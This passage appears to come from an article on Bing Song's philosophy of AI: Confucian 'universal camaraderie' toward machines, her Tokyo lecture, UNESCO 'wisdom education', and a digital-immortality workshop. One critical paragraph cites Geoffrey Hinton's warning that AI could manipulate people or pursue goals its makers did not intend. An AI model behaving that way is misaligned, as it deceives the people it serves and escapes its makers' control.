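Song's later writing on AI deals less with national attitudes and more with how people should treat AI systems. The Berggruen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations* announces a book with her chapter "Universal Camaraderie", which proposes that people regard them as companions. The phrase translates a line by the Confucian philosopher Zhang Zai (1020–1077), who called all people his brothers and sisters and all things his companions. Song credits Yao Zhongqiu's chapter in *Intelligence and Wisdom* with first applying it to AI.

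Song developed the idea in a lecture at the University of Tokyo on 30 May 2025. In her abstract, she described disruptive technology as a philosophical event, one that unsettles people's assumptions about who they are and how they know the world. In her view, printing and the internet did this because they changed ideas of the self and of truth as well as daily work, and AI does it by making people ask where they end and their machines begin.

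In her slides, Song answers with the Chinese word *wu* (物), usually translated "things". *Wu* includes people, animals, stones and tools, and doesn't sharply separate the natural from the manufactured. She describes AI systems as "active" *wu* because they can learn, remember and make decisions. She seems to take the companionship fairly literally, since one slide puts an aphorism by the Chinese AI model DeepSeek next to lines from Oscar Wilde and Victor Hugo.

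Another slide pairs the question "Will humans love us back?" with hitchBOT, a robot that relied on strangers to carry it across countries until vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia in 2015. The example suits her argument because hitchBOT almost certainly felt nothing, yet the attack still revealed something about the attackers. Song thinks people should bring AI into their moral world mainly because their treatment of it prompts them to examine themselves, and only secondarily because of any intelligence or consciousness it may have. People can therefore decide to treat a machine with care without first settling whether it is conscious. The drawback is that the machine matters mostly as an aid to human improvement, whereas most people would think that an AI system's suffering, if it could suffer, mattered for its own sake.

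Song applied these ideas to schools in "Future of education: Going beyond the 'intelligence' paradigm", one of 21 short pieces in UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025). She argues that technologies are internal to humans and reflect their intentions, so "fear of AI systems is, in fact, a fear of fellow human beings." Her remedy is for people to change themselves, and she says the core curriculum should include "wisdom education", a lifelong inquiry into the self, the mind and reality that has no correct answers and does not aim at personal success. She argues that this would also counter the "AI-ization of humans", her term for the habit of measuring people against machines.

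The claim about fear leaves out an important risk, that well-meaning engineers can build a dangerous system by mistake. Song's own Tokyo slides cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI could manipulate people or pursue goals its makers did not intend. Moral education would not show engineers how to find the fault in such a system.

Her contrast between human and machine intelligence also became outdated quickly. She describes machines as bound to particular domains and to linear thinking, but by 2025 a single model could already write software, translate and solve mathematics problems. Her case for wisdom education doesn't depend on the contrast, because people would have reason to think about how to live even if machines outperformed them at everything. But it lacks detail, since she doesn't say what a class would do, who would teach it or how a school could tell whether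 it had worked.

Song's staff page lists one more item from 2025 under "By Bing Song", the Berggruen Institute's report *Imaginaries of Immortality in the Age of AI*, but Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska and Saide Mobayed Vega wrote it. The report is on a project about "digital immortality", the use of AI to imitate the dead. Song co-moderated a session of the project's expert workshop on 22 April. The list also includes conference pages, so it is not a reliable bibliography.

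The workshop bears on her older argument about tradition and AI. In the session she moderated, the Daoist philosopher Chen Xia said that Daoism could accept digital immortality as one more way of pursuing long life. Nowaczyk-Basińska and Mobayed Vega add that Buddhists might see it as a distraction from enlightenment, and that for Confucians it could fulfil duties to the dead. Members of the public at three related dinners were often more suspicious, and some drew on Chinese tradition to reject the technology. One said that the living and the dead do not mix even at the Qingming Festival, when families tend graves, and that "The door must remain closed." The guests had answered a call on the Institute's WeChat account, so they don't represent the country. Song was more interested in what AI could do for the living, and suggested that it might support a kind of education that gets people into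 "a habit of thinking about death".
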